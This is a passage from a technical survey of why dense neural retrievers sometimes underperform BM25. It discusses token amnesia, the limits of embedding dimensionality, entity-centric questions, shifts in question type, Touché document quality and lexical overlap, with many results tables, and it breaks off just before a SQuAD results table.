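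The intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation because only the vectors change. It still doesn't prove that token amnesia caused the original failures. Write q and p for the original vectors of a query and a passage, and a and b for the additions before λ scales them. The new score is:

(q + λa) · (p + λb) = q · p + λ(a · p + q · b) + λ²(a · b)

The last term compares the two texts' words directly, much as BM25 does, so it could improve the ranking even if neither original vector had lost anything. Enrichment also adds every word in the text, including words that already ranked high in the text's list. A sharper test would compare the gain from adding back only the words a vector had lost with the gain from adding an equal number of words it had kept.

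Ram and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. On the EntityQuestions development set, enrichment raised DPR's top-20 accuracy from 50.4 to 65.2 percent, but only to 57.7 percent when all words had equal weight. So about half of the gain depended on giving rare words more weight.

### Training a dense model to imitate BM25

Enrichment adds words by a calculation outside the encoder. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether an encoder could learn to keep the words by itself. The paper mentions a known failure of DPR, which misses the character's name in the question "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?" Some researchers had argued that dense retrievers are inherently bad at keeping such words.

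Chen and colleagues trained a model with the same architecture and vector size as DPR to reproduce BM25's rankings. They used 37 million sentences from Wikipedia as queries. For each sentence, BM25's ten highest-ranked passages served as correct answers and lower-ranked passages served as negatives, so the training used no human labels. They first tried to make the model copy BM25's scores or its exact order, but this failed. The ordinary contrastive loss worked, provided each query had more than one correct passage.

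They call the result a lexical model. To compare its rankings with BM25's, they used rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list. They also shuffled the words of each question at random, which doesn't affect BM25 because it ignores word order. These are the results on Natural Questions:

| Model | Overlap with BM25 | Top-20 accuracy | With shuffled words |
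|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| DPR | 0.104 | 77.4% | 69.4% |
| Lexical model, Wikipedia sentences | 0.508 | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Lexical model, generated questions | 0.603 | 62.7% | 62.6% |

The version in the last row was trained on 65 million machine-written questions. Shuffling the words in each question lowered DPR's score by eight points but barely changed the lexical models' scores, so the lexical models seem to treat a question as an unordered set of words.

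A model that matched only common words could also pass the shuffling test, so EntityQuestions is a better check on names. On that dataset, the model trained on Wikipedia sentences reached a top-20 accuracy of 68.4 percent, against 70.8 for BM25 and 56.6 for DPR. (Chen and colleagues average over individual questions, which may be why DPR's score is higher than in the tests by Ram and colleagues.) A vector of DPR's size can therefore hold enough information about words to match most names, and DPR's training explains its failures better than the size of its vectors does.

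But the lexical model lacked much of DPR's ability to match different words with the same meaning, and its top-20 accuracy on Natural Questions was about 16 points lower. So Chen and colleagues combined the two models into one retriever, called SPAR. The scores below are top-20 accuracy on the Natural Questions test set.

| Retriever | Vector length | Top-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 768 | 78.3% |
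| Two separately trained DPR models, joined end to end | 1,536 | 79.8% |
| DPR and the lexical model, added together | 768 | 81.3% |
| DPR and the lexical model, joined end to end | 1,536 | 82.2% |
| Lexical model, then trained further as DPR | 768 | 78.1% |

Adding the lexical model without lengthening the vector helped more than doubling the vector's length with a second DPR model. One vector of 768 numbers can evidently serve both purposes to a useful extent.

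The encoder in the last row of the table started with the lexical model's parameters, then went through DPR's usual training on Natural Questions, and ended up no better than ordinary DPR. The most likely reason is that the usual training doesn't reward an encoder for keeping its ability to match words, even when it starts with that ability.

The amount of training text mattered too. Chen and colleagues also trained a lexical model on only the 59,000 training questions from Natural Questions. On a small validation collection, it ranked BM25's top passage with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.765, compared with 0.924 for the model trained on Wikipedia sentences. They expected larger training sets to help partly because these expose a model to more rare words, but more data could also help in other ways. The Wikipedia model also carried over fairly well to other text. On MS MARCO, its MRR@10 was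 0.158, compared with 0.173 for a lexical model trained on MS MARCO passages and 0.187 for BM25 itself.

Keeping word information in a short vector doesn't require training if the method of comparison can change. BM25 can be treated as representing each passage by a very long list of word weights, most of them zero. Lin and Lin (2022), in *A Dense Representation Framework for Lexical and Semantic Matching*, cut such lists into 768 slices and keep only the largest weight in each slice, along with its position. When they compare two texts, a slice counts only if the positions match. This lowers retrieval accuracy by less than 1 percent, or by less than 5 percent with 128 slices. But an ordinary inner product cannot use the stored positions, so the result doesn't apply directly to a retriever like DPR.

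### Is one vector too small?

A vector that can match most names might still have too few dimensions for other searches. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions limits which combinations of documents a search can return. In the simplest case, vectors have one dimension, so each document is a point on a line. If three documents are at 1, 2 and 3, a positive query ranks 3 and 2 highest and a negative query ranks 1 and 2 highest, so no query can return 1 and 3 as the top two.

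For the general case, suppose that every set of k documents out of n is the right answer to some query, and that the right documents must outscore all others by at least 2γ. All vectors have length 1. Weller and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions d must then satisfy

d ≥ ln(number of possible sets of k documents) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

The proof compares volumes. If two queries have different sets of right answers, their vectors must be at least 2γ apart, because each must score high with a document that scores low with the other. Balls of radius γ around these vectors therefore don't overlap. They all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ, whose volume is (1 + 1/γ)^d times that of a small ball, so there can be at most that many sets of right answers.

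With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the minimum is 12 dimensions for pairs, 52 for sets of ten and 425 for sets of 100. Current models have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. But these are only minimums, so Weller and colleagues also adjusted the vectors directly, without any text or encoder, until every pair of documents was retrievable. With 45 dimensions, this worked for up to 626 documents. They extrapolated the trend to 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions, far beyond the sizes they tested.

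They then built LIMIT, a test with very simple language. Each document lists fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes, and each query asks who likes one particular thing, such as Hawaiian pizza. Each of the 1,000 queries has two right answers, and together these answers cover nearly every possible pair among 46 of the documents. The full version adds almost 50,000 other documents.

| Retriever | Full version, recall in top 100 | 46 documents, recall in top 2 |
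|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (late interaction) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever (dense, 4,096 dimensions) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (dense, 4,096 dimensions) | 4.8% | 19.0% |

LIMIT shows that a vector can lose one familiar word among many, but it is much weaker evidence that the vectors are too small. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-document version when they adjust the vectors directly, yet models with 4,096 dimensions fail on it. They acknowledge that the models must have other weaknesses.

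In their training experiment, a model with 1,024 dimensions reached 99.8 percent recall in the top ten after training on the test queries themselves, and a version with 32 dimensions reached 98.4 percent. After training on similar queries about other things people like, the larger model reached only 2.8 percent. The vectors could represent the answers, but training on similar queries didn't teach the model a general way to represent what a person likes.

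BM25's success on LIMIT also depends on exact word matches. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25 lost more than 89 percent of its score on the small version, while Qwen3 lost 39 percent.

### What the replies found

Several papers from 2026 question whether the number of dimensions is the real obstacle. *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves that 2k dimensions are enough to retrieve every set of up to k documents, however large the collection is, so four dimensions are enough for pairs.

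Their construction places the documents along a curve by giving each one a different number t between 0 and 1 and the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). The query for the documents at a and b comes from the polynomial −(t − a)²(t − b)², which equals zero at a and b and is negative everywhere else. Its coefficients, apart from the constant, form a query vector that ranks exactly those two documents at the top.

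However, the differences in score can be extremely small. If a is 0.5, b is 0.6 and another document is at 0.500001, the wrong document scores only about 0.00000000000001 below the right ones. Computers usually store vectors with far less precision than that. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and Weller and colleagues require a minimum gap because of it.

However, requiring a gap creates a different limit. In a later version, Wang and colleagues show that in a large collection, the largest gap any vectors can guarantee for every set of k documents is about 1/√k. For sets of 100 this is 0.1, half the gap of 0.2 that Weller and colleagues use in their calculation. Their minimum of 425 dimensions is correct as a lower bound, but no number of dimensions would be enough to guarantee a gap of 0.2.

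In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions are needed to get close to the largest possible gap. The number is proportional to k × ln(n/k), so it grows very slowly with the size of the collection. They also found that a different loss function could produce working vectors in far fewer dimensions than the contrastive loss Weller and colleagues had used. The trend behind the predicted limit of 1.7 million documents may therefore partly reflect the loss function.

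The discussion so far concerns ideal vectors. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) examined real models' document vectors on 20 datasets from LIMIT, BEIR and BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning. They kept these vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate a query vector that ranked the right documents as high as possible. The calculated vectors reached at least 95 percent recall on nearly every dataset, while actual query encoders rarely exceeded 50 percent, even after training on similar queries.

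This shows that the documents remain distinguishable, but not that each vector stores all of its document's words. A query vector with hundreds of adjustable numbers, tuned using the correct answers, can often single out a document by some accidental feature of its vector. A real query encoder has to find the right direction from the query's words alone.

Wikum and colleagues show how hard that can be on LIMIT. After training, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered the training queries perfectly, but its recall on new queries was only 6.8 percent, even though every relevant document had appeared in training. A late-interaction model reached 99.8 percent on the same queries, probably because it compares tokens and so can match words directly. They caution that single vectors might do better with another training method.

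There are also tasks for which one vector is too small. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Garg and Shiragur, 2026) constructs a family of queries and documents for which a single vector would need exponential size, while a set of vectors needs only polynomial size. On a benchmark based on this construction, further training barely helped single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector models.

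These limits come from the number of ways in which queries combine documents, so they would remain even if every word in the collection were common in the retriever's training data. Ordinary test sets contain few such combinations. Weller and colleagues calculated the share of document pairs in which both documents are relevant to the same query. It is 8.5 percent in LIMIT, 0.14 percent in SciFact, 0.004 percent in HotpotQA and zero in Natural Questions. Many vectors also seem to have spare room, since *Learning to Select* (2026) reports that six models ranked about as well or better with only 20 to 40 percent of their dimensions, chosen separately for each query.

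TREC-COVID may be an exception within BEIR. Its queries have a median of 529 relevant documents in the data Wikum and colleagues used, and it was the one clear case where even their calculated query vectors fell well short. For most other targets, vector size probably doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. TAS-B's vectors have the same number of dimensions on MS MARCO, where it easily beats BM25, and on BioASQ, where it loses.

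## Is the trouble new words or new kinds of question?

If a vector can hold a name but the encoder leaves it out, the cause must be what the encoder has learned. The name may be new to the encoder, or the encoder may handle new names in general but lack training on questions that depend on them. EntityQuestions can help separate these explanations because each of its questions combines a fixed pattern with a name.

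### Simple questions about named things

Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, built the dataset from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things. They chose 24 kinds of fact, wrote a question pattern for each, and filled in up to 1,000 names per pattern. The retrievers search the same Wikipedia passages that DPR uses for Natural Questions, so only the questions are new. These are some of the top-20 accuracies, with [E] standing for the name:

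| Questions | DPR trained on Natural Questions | DPR trained on four datasets | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 79.4% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 56.7% | 72.0% |
| Who is [E]'s child? | 19.2% | 33.8% | 85.0% |
| Where was [E] born? | 25.4% | 41.8% | 75.3% |
| Who is [E] married to? | 35.6% | 48.1% | 89.7% |
| Who was [E] created by? | 54.1% | 57.7% | 72.6% |
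| Where is the headquarter of [E]? | 70.0% | 72.0% | 85.0% |
| Who is the author of [E]? | 75.7% | 77.8% | 73.0% |

The first DPR model scores 30 points lower on EntityQuestions than on Natural Questions, while BM25 scores almost eight points higher. The DPR model beats BM25 on only three of the 24 patterns, and the gaps between the two are especially large for questions about people.

Some of DPR's mistakes look like trouble with an unfamiliar name. For "Who was Veep created by?", about an American television comedy, its first two results are passages about Beep the Meep, an alien from a *Doctor Who* comic strip. But DPR also fails on "Where was Mason Proper founded?", about a rock band, even though "Mason" and "proper" are ordinary words. It returns passages on George Mason, the history of Freemasonry and the surname Mason. A list of words missing from the training text would not have predicted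 this failure.

Sciavolino and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by sorting names by the number of Wikipedia links that point to them. On questions about birthplaces and creators, DPR did well with the most-linked names and much worse with rarer ones, while BM25's accuracy changed less. DPR also generally did better on names that occurred in its training questions than on random names of similar popularity. This suggests that labelled examples matter as well as pretraining. But DPR usually trains on a passage about a name along with the question, so it may have memorised those passages.

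Pretraining that concentrates on names helps somewhat. REALM, a dense retriever pretrained to recover hidden names and dates, scored 59.9 percent on EntityQuestions, against 79.5 percent for BM25 on the same passages. These passages are longer than DPR's, which makes the test easier. In *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation* (2022), similar pretraining raised DPR from 51.1 to 60.6 percent, still well below BM25's 71.2.

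### Training on one kind of question

These results fit the vocabulary explanation, but the next experiment by Sciavolino and colleagues shows that it is incomplete. They gave DPR extra training on a single question pattern, using at most 8,000 facts, and then tested it on the same pattern with different names. The training and test facts shared no tokens.

| Extra training | Birthplace | Headquarters | Creator |
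|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 70.0% | 54.1% |
| Both encoders | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Both encoders, differently worded pattern | 74.7% | 79.9% | 76.2% |
| Passage encoder only | 72.8% | 84.2% | 78.0% |
| Question encoder only | 45.4% | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| BM25 | 75.3% | 85.0% | 72.6% |

Training the retriever on extra birthplace questions almost triples its accuracy on such questions, bringing it close to BM25's, even though the extra questions contain none of the test names. So unseen names alone can't explain the original failure. The exact wording matters little, since training on "What is the birthplace of [E]?" works just as well when the test asks "Where was [E] born?"

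BERT's pretraining text probably contained most of the names missing from the extra examples, because it included English Wikipedia. The ban on shared tokens probably applied to whole words, because it would be hard to choose thousands of names without repeating any of BERT's short fragments. The experiment doesn't show how DPR would handle a name that was absent from the pretraining text, such as "velmar".

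Training DPR's passage encoder alone supplied almost all of the gain on birthplace and headquarters questions, so the original question vectors must already have contained enough information to identify most of the names. Training the question encoder alone supplied only about 40 percent of the gain on birthplaces and 20 percent on headquarters. It should have fixed most of the problem if DPR had merely failed to recognise what the questions ask for. The passage vectors were the weaker side, which fits the idea of token amnesia. Creator questions are a partial exception, because training the question encoder alone supplied three quarters of the gain and lifted DPR slightly above BM25.

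Sciavolino and colleagues plotted the passage vectors in two dimensions. The passages that answer birthplace questions sat close together before the extra training and were more spread out afterwards. Such plots distort distances, so this is only suggestive. But an encoder would plausibly give similar vectors to thousands of biographies that all open with a name, a date and a place, and training on birthplace questions rewards it for telling them apart.

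Both the name and the question pattern affect DPR's accuracy. DPR handles common names in unfamiliar patterns and rare names in patterns it was trained on, but it does badly on rare names in unfamiliar patterns.

### How far does the extra training carry over?

If training on birthplaces taught DPR to store rare names in general, it should help with the other patterns too. The next table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, on the pattern used for training, and on average over all 24 patterns. (The scores on the trained patterns differ a little from those above, apparently because they come from separate runs.)

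| Extra training data | Natural Questions | Trained pattern | All patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | | 49.7% |
| Birthplace | 62.8% | 74.3% | 56.2% |
| Birthplace and Natural Questions | 70.8% | 52.0% | 47.4% |
| Headquarters | 71.6% | 80.3% | 53.3% |
| Headquarters and Natural Questions | 75.1% | 81.3% | 49.5% |
| Creator | 70.8% | 80.8% | 52.3% |
| Creator and Natural Questions | 72.6% | 72.3% | 44.1% |
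| BM25 | 64.4% | | 72.0% |

Training DPR on birthplace questions lowers its score on Natural Questions by 17 points, putting it below BM25. Its average over all question patterns rises by 6.5 points, but about two of those points come from the birthplace pattern. The other 23 patterns gain 4.7 points on average. After training on questions about creators, they gain only 1.6.

Mixing the original training questions back in preserves some of the accuracy on Natural Questions, but it removes the benefit for other patterns. Average accuracy on the other 23 patterns is about 3.6 points lower than before any extra training with the birthplace mixture, and about 6.6 points lower with the creator mixture. Closely related patterns, such as places of death, may well have done better than these averages. Even so, what DPR learns about names seems to depend heavily on the questions it was trained on.

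Training on more varied data improved accuracy. Sciavolino and colleagues trained one DPR model from scratch on about 70,000 questions from PAQ, a large set of machine-written questions about Wikipedia, and another in the same way on Natural Questions, which has slightly fewer questions. On EntityQuestions, the PAQ model scored 59.3 percent and the Natural Questions model scored 45.1 percent. When they then trained a separate question encoder for each question pattern and kept the passage encoders fixed, the scores rose to 68.4 and 61.6 percent respectively. PAQ probably covers both more names and more kinds of question, so its advantage doesn't favour either explanation.

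### Do newer models still miss rare names?

Scores on EntityQuestions for the embedding models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. In *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, Shavarani and Sarkar (2024) retested some older retrievers and found that ANCE narrowly beat BM25, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.536 against 0.522, while DPR scored 0.456. But they kept only questions about the 500,000 most-linked Wikipedia pages. Since DPR's accuracy falls as names become rarer, leaving out rare names makes the test much easier for dense retrievers.

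A dense retriever can beat BM25 on the full set without training on that set's patterns. Chen and colleagues built SPAR by joining DPR to a dense imitation of BM25, and it reached 73.6 percent, against 70.8 for BM25. Comparing the question and passage directly also improves accuracy. In *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation*, a language model re-ranked the top 1,000 passages from each retriever, which raised top-20 accuracy by 8 to 20 points. BM25's accuracy rose from 71.2 to 79.3 percent.

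Newer models have done well on the related task of entity linking, which means matching a name in a text to the right entry in a reference work. In *LELA* (2026), Qwen3-Embedding-4B put the correct entry in its top ten 90 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for BM25. However, the model only had to rank a list of candidates for each name, which is much easier than finding the right passage among 21 million.

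Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, report that eight neural retrievers, including Qwen3-Embedding and NV-Embed, all have "blind spots", articles that are persistently hard to find. They used the opening paragraph of one Wikipedia article as the query and checked whether a related article ranked in the top 50 of 800 candidates. Contriever succeeded only about 11 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for random ordering. For all eight retrievers, a small model could partly predict from an article's vector whether it would be hard to find.

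But these queries don't name the missing article. Given a paragraph about Romanesque architecture, for example, a retriever might have to find the article on a particular church. The test therefore measures whether related subjects have similar vectors, and a retriever could fail it but still do well on EntityQuestions.

### Counting the kinds of question

EntityQuestions varies the pattern within one narrow type of question. Ren and colleagues looked for a broader effect by sorting the queries in their training and target sets into nine types, such as "what", "who", yes/no and declarative. They measured the variety of types in each set by its entropy, which is the negative sum of p × ln(p) over the types, where p is each type's share of the queries. It is 0 if all queries have the same type and 2.20 if the nine types are equally common.

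| Training queries | Declarative | Entropy | Average MRR@10 × 100 on six targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 26.3% | 1.664 | 37.4 |
| Natural Questions | 10.6% | 1.648 | 31.2 |
| HotpotQA | 49.2% | 1.410 | 23.3 |
| TriviaQA | 46.0% | 1.371 | 31.2 |
| SearchQA | 98.9% | 0.063 | 31.4 |

Ren and colleagues conclude, citing MS MARCO, that training on a greater variety of question types helps a model transfer. The other four training datasets give this little support. SearchQA has almost no variety of question types, yet models trained on it transfer as well as those trained on Natural Questions. Models trained on HotpotQA do much worse than either.

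They also suggest that a source works better when its question types match the target's, as with SearchQA on SciFact and ArguAna, where almost all queries are declarative. SearchQA beats the other Wikipedia-based sources on those targets, but it leads TriviaQA by less than half a point, even though fewer than half of TriviaQA's queries are declarative. MS MARCO beats both, though only a quarter of its queries are declarative.

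The categories are also crude because they depend only on a query's first word. Any query that doesn't begin with a question word or a verb like "is" or "can" counts as declarative. A web search like "statin muscle pain" is therefore in the same category as a scientific claim, a paper title or a 200-word argument. A question that starts with "In which city" also counts as declarative.

Question type is also hard to separate from vocabulary. Most question words are stop words, so they don't directly affect the measured overlap. But "who" questions tend to contain names, and "how much" questions tend to contain goods and prices, so a source with the same kinds of question as the target will often share more of its other words.

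### Changing the questions within MS MARCO

The MS-Shift experiments avoid some of these problems because they stay within one collection. Besides leaving out whole topics, Lupart and colleagues left out groups of queries defined by question word or length. The table gives the relative loss in MRR@10, calculated as in the topic test.

| Queries left out of training | Dense | SPLADE | ColBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
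| "What" and definitions | 15.8% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| "How" | 24.8% | 26.8% | 14.0% |
| "Who", "when", "where", "which" | 15.8% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Short queries | 12.5% | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Long queries | 7.0% | 10.4% | 2.7% |

The dense retriever loses 19 percent on average when a question-word group is missing, compared with 11 percent when a topic is missing. Its worst result is on "how" questions, which often ask for instructions, while most other queries ask for a fact. These results suggest that a new kind of question can reduce accuracy at least as much as a new subject with its own terminology.

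However, the question-word groups also shared less vocabulary with the remaining queries than most topics did, which could explain part of the difference.

None of these changes pushes a neural model below BM25. On "how" questions, the dense retriever's MRR@10 falls from 0.260 to 0.196, but BM25 scores only 0.147. Leaving out one topic or one kind of question is therefore not enough to reproduce the losses to BM25 seen on BEIR, where the passages and often the task change too. The length test is also mild, because "long" means longer than the MS MARCO median of six words.

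### When a relevant passage is not an answer

Some BEIR datasets change what counts as relevant. In ArguAna, the query is an argument from a debate website and the only correct result is its best counterargument. *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?* calls this a relevance shift. ArguAna also changes the query format, since its queries are very long.

The collection contains the query itself, which is the text most similar to the query, so Velev and Spitz follow common practice and exclude it from the results. If it stayed in first place, a retriever that ranked the counterargument second could score only 0.63 instead of 1.

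A change of task can evidently hurt one design and leave another well ahead of BM25. In the 2021 BEIR tests on ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument to a given argument, the dense retrievers TAS-B and ANCE scored 0.429 and 0.415, against 0.315 for BM25. The re-ranker, the best system on average, scored only 0.311. A counterargument covers the same subject as the original argument, so a vector that captures the subject of a whole text can often find it. The re-ranker's training on questions and answers may have been less useful here.

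### Why do dense retrievers do so badly on Touché?

The queries in Touché are questions like "Should bottled water be banned?", and the collection consists of 382,545 arguments from debate websites. BM25 beat all 32 other retrievers on this dataset in the 2026 comparison. The dataset's vocabulary is fairly ordinary, so it is a good place to look for causes other than unfamiliar words.

Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, found that neural models often return very short texts. Each document has a title that states a claim and a body that should argue for it, but some debaters wrote almost nothing in the body. For the query "Should social security be privatized?", the top result from the dense retriever DRAGON+ has a title that closely repeats the question and a body containing only the word "Pass".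 The model matched the query's words, but the document is useless because it contains no argument.

Thakur and colleagues counted how many of the top ten results had fewer than 20 words and no label marking them as relevant. They then removed all titles and every document whose body had fewer than 20 words. Finally, they hired annotators to judge the previously unjudged results.

| Retriever | Short and not marked relevant | Original nDCG@10 | After cleaning | After new judgements |
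|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.8% | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ (several vectors per text) | 4.5% | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 14.6% | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 26.5% | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 35.9% | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 51.6% | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

TAS-B's score more than quadruples, and it now trails BM25 by 10.3 points instead of 20.5. Half of the original gap therefore came from very short documents, titles and missing judgements. Unfamiliar vocabulary can't have caused that half, because neither the queries nor the model's training changed.

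BM25 treats length differently. Suppose a text of average length contains a query word once. With the settings used here (k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4), the fraction in the BM25 formula is 0.53. If we paste a second copy of the text after the first, the query word's count and the text's length both double, and the fraction rises to 0.61. It rises because b is less than 1, so the penalty for length doesn't fully cancel the benefit of repetition. A long argument that keeps repeating the query's words therefore has an advantage over a short one.

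Thakur and colleagues ran this copying test on real documents. BM25 scored the longer version at least as high as the shorter one 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 35.2 percent for TAS-B and 39.2 percent for DRAGON+. Pasted copies are artificial, but the results show that these dense retrievers don't favor longer text the way BM25 does.

Their explanation is that every text gets a vector with the same number of dimensions, whatever its length. That can't fully explain the result, because dense retrievers whose vectors have the same number of dimensions differ a lot in how often they return short texts. The original BEIR study included a more direct test, which compared two models trained identically on MS MARCO except for the similarity measure. One used the inner product, and the other used cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's magnitude, so a longer text can't gain from having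 a vector of greater magnitude.

The cosine model was biased toward shorter documents on every dataset. On TREC-COVID, where about a quarter of the documents are titles without abstracts, it scored 15.3 points lower than the other model. This is a large difference on a specialist biomedical collection, even though both models were trained on the same vocabulary. But TAS-B uses the inner product, so its bias toward short texts must have another cause.

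On the cleaned and rejudged version of Touché, BM25 still leads the best neural model, DRAGON+, by almost seven points. The exact margin is uncertain because there are only 49 queries and agreement between annotators was modest. Some of the margin may exist because the neural models cut documents off after 512 tokens, and relevant arguments are often longer.

Thakur and colleagues replaced the 2,214 judged documents with summaries by GPT-3.5, which raised the scores of DRAGON+ and CITADEL+ and lowered BM25's. But they left the other documents unsummarised, so the neural models may have ranked the summaries higher because they were cleaner than the raw debate posts around them. The result therefore doesn't establish that the cut-off was the cause.

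## Do questions that share words with their answers favour BM25?

Touché's words are mostly ordinary, yet BM25 still led by almost seven points after the collection was cleaned and rejudged. The wording of the documents may explain some of that lead. For the question "Should social security be privatized?", BM25's first result is titled "Social security should be privatized", which repeats every word of the question. Because BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the question, it is very likely to rank such a document highly.

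BM25 will score unusually well on a test set in which many questions share words with their answers. A dense retriever can fall behind BM25 on such a set without having lost any accuracy.

### Measuring lexical coverage

Lexical coverage is the share of a query's words that also occur in its relevant passage:

coverage = number of different query words found in the passage / number of different query words

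Leaving out stop words, the question about social security has three words, and all three occur in the title, so its coverage is 1.

A collection of Bengali farming advice provides an example of low coverage. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (Reza, Maria and Nimi, 2026) gives this farmer's question, translated into English: "My chickpea plants' leaves are turning yellow and drooping, what should I do?" The right entry is about controlling wilt disease in chickpeas. Only two of the question's six content words, "chickpea" and "plant", occur in the entry's title and summary, so coverage is 2/6, or 0.33.

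The result depends on whether stop words count. In Karpukhin and colleagues' example about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, the passage contains six of the question's nine different words, so coverage is 0.67. Without stop words, it contains two of four, and coverage falls to 0.50.

Coverage is crude in other ways too. It weights a rare name the same as a common verb, and it tends to be higher for long passages because they contain more words. It also doesn't account for the wrong passages, which may share just as many words with the query. But it uses no training data, so it measures the mismatch between query and passage separately from the vocabulary gap between training and target text.

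### What six datasets can show

Ren and colleagues calculated coverage, which they call the overlap coefficient, for their six target datasets and compared it with how far dense models scored above or below BM25. Except on Quora, BM25 generally did better where coverage was high, as on BioASQ and SciFact, and the dense models did better where it was low, as on FiQA.

These are the MRR@10 scores, multiplied by 100, for BM25 and for the dense retriever RocketQAv2 with two different training sets:

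| Target | BM25 | Trained on MS MARCO | Trained on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 46.0 | 30.9 | 24.1 |
| SciFact | 62.2 | 48.0 | 40.5 |
| Quora | 73.8 | 71.4 | 76.8 |
| ArguAna | 20.8 | 21.6 | 9.7 |
| SciDocs | 20.7 | 24.1 | 24.3 |
| FiQA | 29.7 | 35.1 | 23.9 |

Ren and colleagues explain the exception by noting that Quora pairs each question with a duplicate, and duplicates have similar wording. That explains the high coverage, but not why BM25 fails to benefit from it. Perhaps many of the wrong candidates also have wording similar to the query's. The documents are all short questions, so two of them can share most of their words and still differ in meaning.

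Six datasets is a small sample. If we allow any one of them to be an exception, 26 of the 720 possible orders match the predicted order, so a random order would match about 4 percent of the time. Ren and colleagues report only an overall tendency.

The two datasets named as having high coverage both consist of scientific or biomedical text. A dense retriever trained on web searches might do badly on them because of unfamiliar vocabulary, whatever their coverage, so the comparison can't separate the effect of vocabulary from that of coverage.

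Coverage also can't explain why the winner changes with the training data. On FiQA and ArguAna, the model trained on MS MARCO beats BM25 and the one trained on Natural Questions loses to it. On Quora, only the model trained on Natural Questions beats BM25. Within each dataset, coverage is the same for both models because they are tested on the same queries and passages.

### Changing the words of a query

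Editing queries gives more direct evidence. *What the Query Remembers*, the study of searches for Arabic poems, used two sets of queries, each with one correct poem. Mean coverage was 0.37 in the first set, whose writers could quote words they remembered from the poem, and 0.15 in the second, whose writers described the poem in abstract terms.

On the first set, BM25 ranked the right poem in its top five for 74.6 percent of queries, compared with 71.7 percent for the best dense model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a difference that could be due to chance. On the second set, the figures were 39.2 percent for BM25 and 74.8 percent for the best dense model. The two sets also used different collections, so the researchers edited queries from the first set while keeping the target poems the same.

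| Edit | BM25 before | BM25 after | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an opening half-verse from the poem (164 queries) | 62.2% | 100% | 64.6% | 87.8% |
| Rewrite the quoted words (79 queries) | 100% | 64.6% | 86.1% | 67.1% |

The second edit is the cleaner test of shared wording, because adding a half-verse also gives the retriever more information about the poem, which should help any system. Rewriting kept the meaning, the proper names and the approximate length but eliminated BM25's lead. Shared wording was therefore why BM25 was ahead on these queries.

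Dense models also rely on shared words. Qwen3 lost 19 points without the quotations, and another dense model, gte, lost 38, slightly more than BM25. The researchers wrote the queries themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often real readers quote a poem.

However, more copying doesn't always widen BM25's lead. In *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval*, Mori, Yih and colleagues (2025) studied judgments of the European Union's Court of Justice. Each query is a paragraph that cites earlier judgments, and the relevant passages are the paragraphs it cites. BM25 found 63.6 percent of the cited paragraphs in its top five results, slightly more than the 61.3 percent found by OpenAI's Ada-v2, the best dense model without tuning.

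The court often quotes itself almost word for word. In the 2,292 cases where both retrievers found everything, the query and the cited paragraph shared an average of 56 three-word sequences. In the 359 cases where BM25 found everything and Ada-v2 found nothing, the average was 42. When nearly the whole query is a quotation, a dense retriever can evidently find the cited paragraph too.

BM25 had the advantage when the quotation was only part of a longer query. One query covered two legal subjects, and the cited paragraph concerned the second, but four of Ada-v2's top five results were about the first subject. A dense retriever has to represent both subjects in one vector, while BM25 adds up word matches separately, so a passage on either subject can score well. But Mori and colleagues left out the cases in which only the dense model succeeded, so we don't know how much wording those queries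 shared with their cited paragraphs.

### When the question writer can see the answer

Test sets can have high coverage because of how people make them. The best-known example is SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Its annotators looked at a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote questions that it answers. They could easily reuse its words, whereas someone typing a question into a search engine hasn't seen the answer yet.

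SQuAD was the only one of five datasets on which DPR lost to BM25 in the tests by Karpukhin and colleagues. These are the top-20 accuracies:

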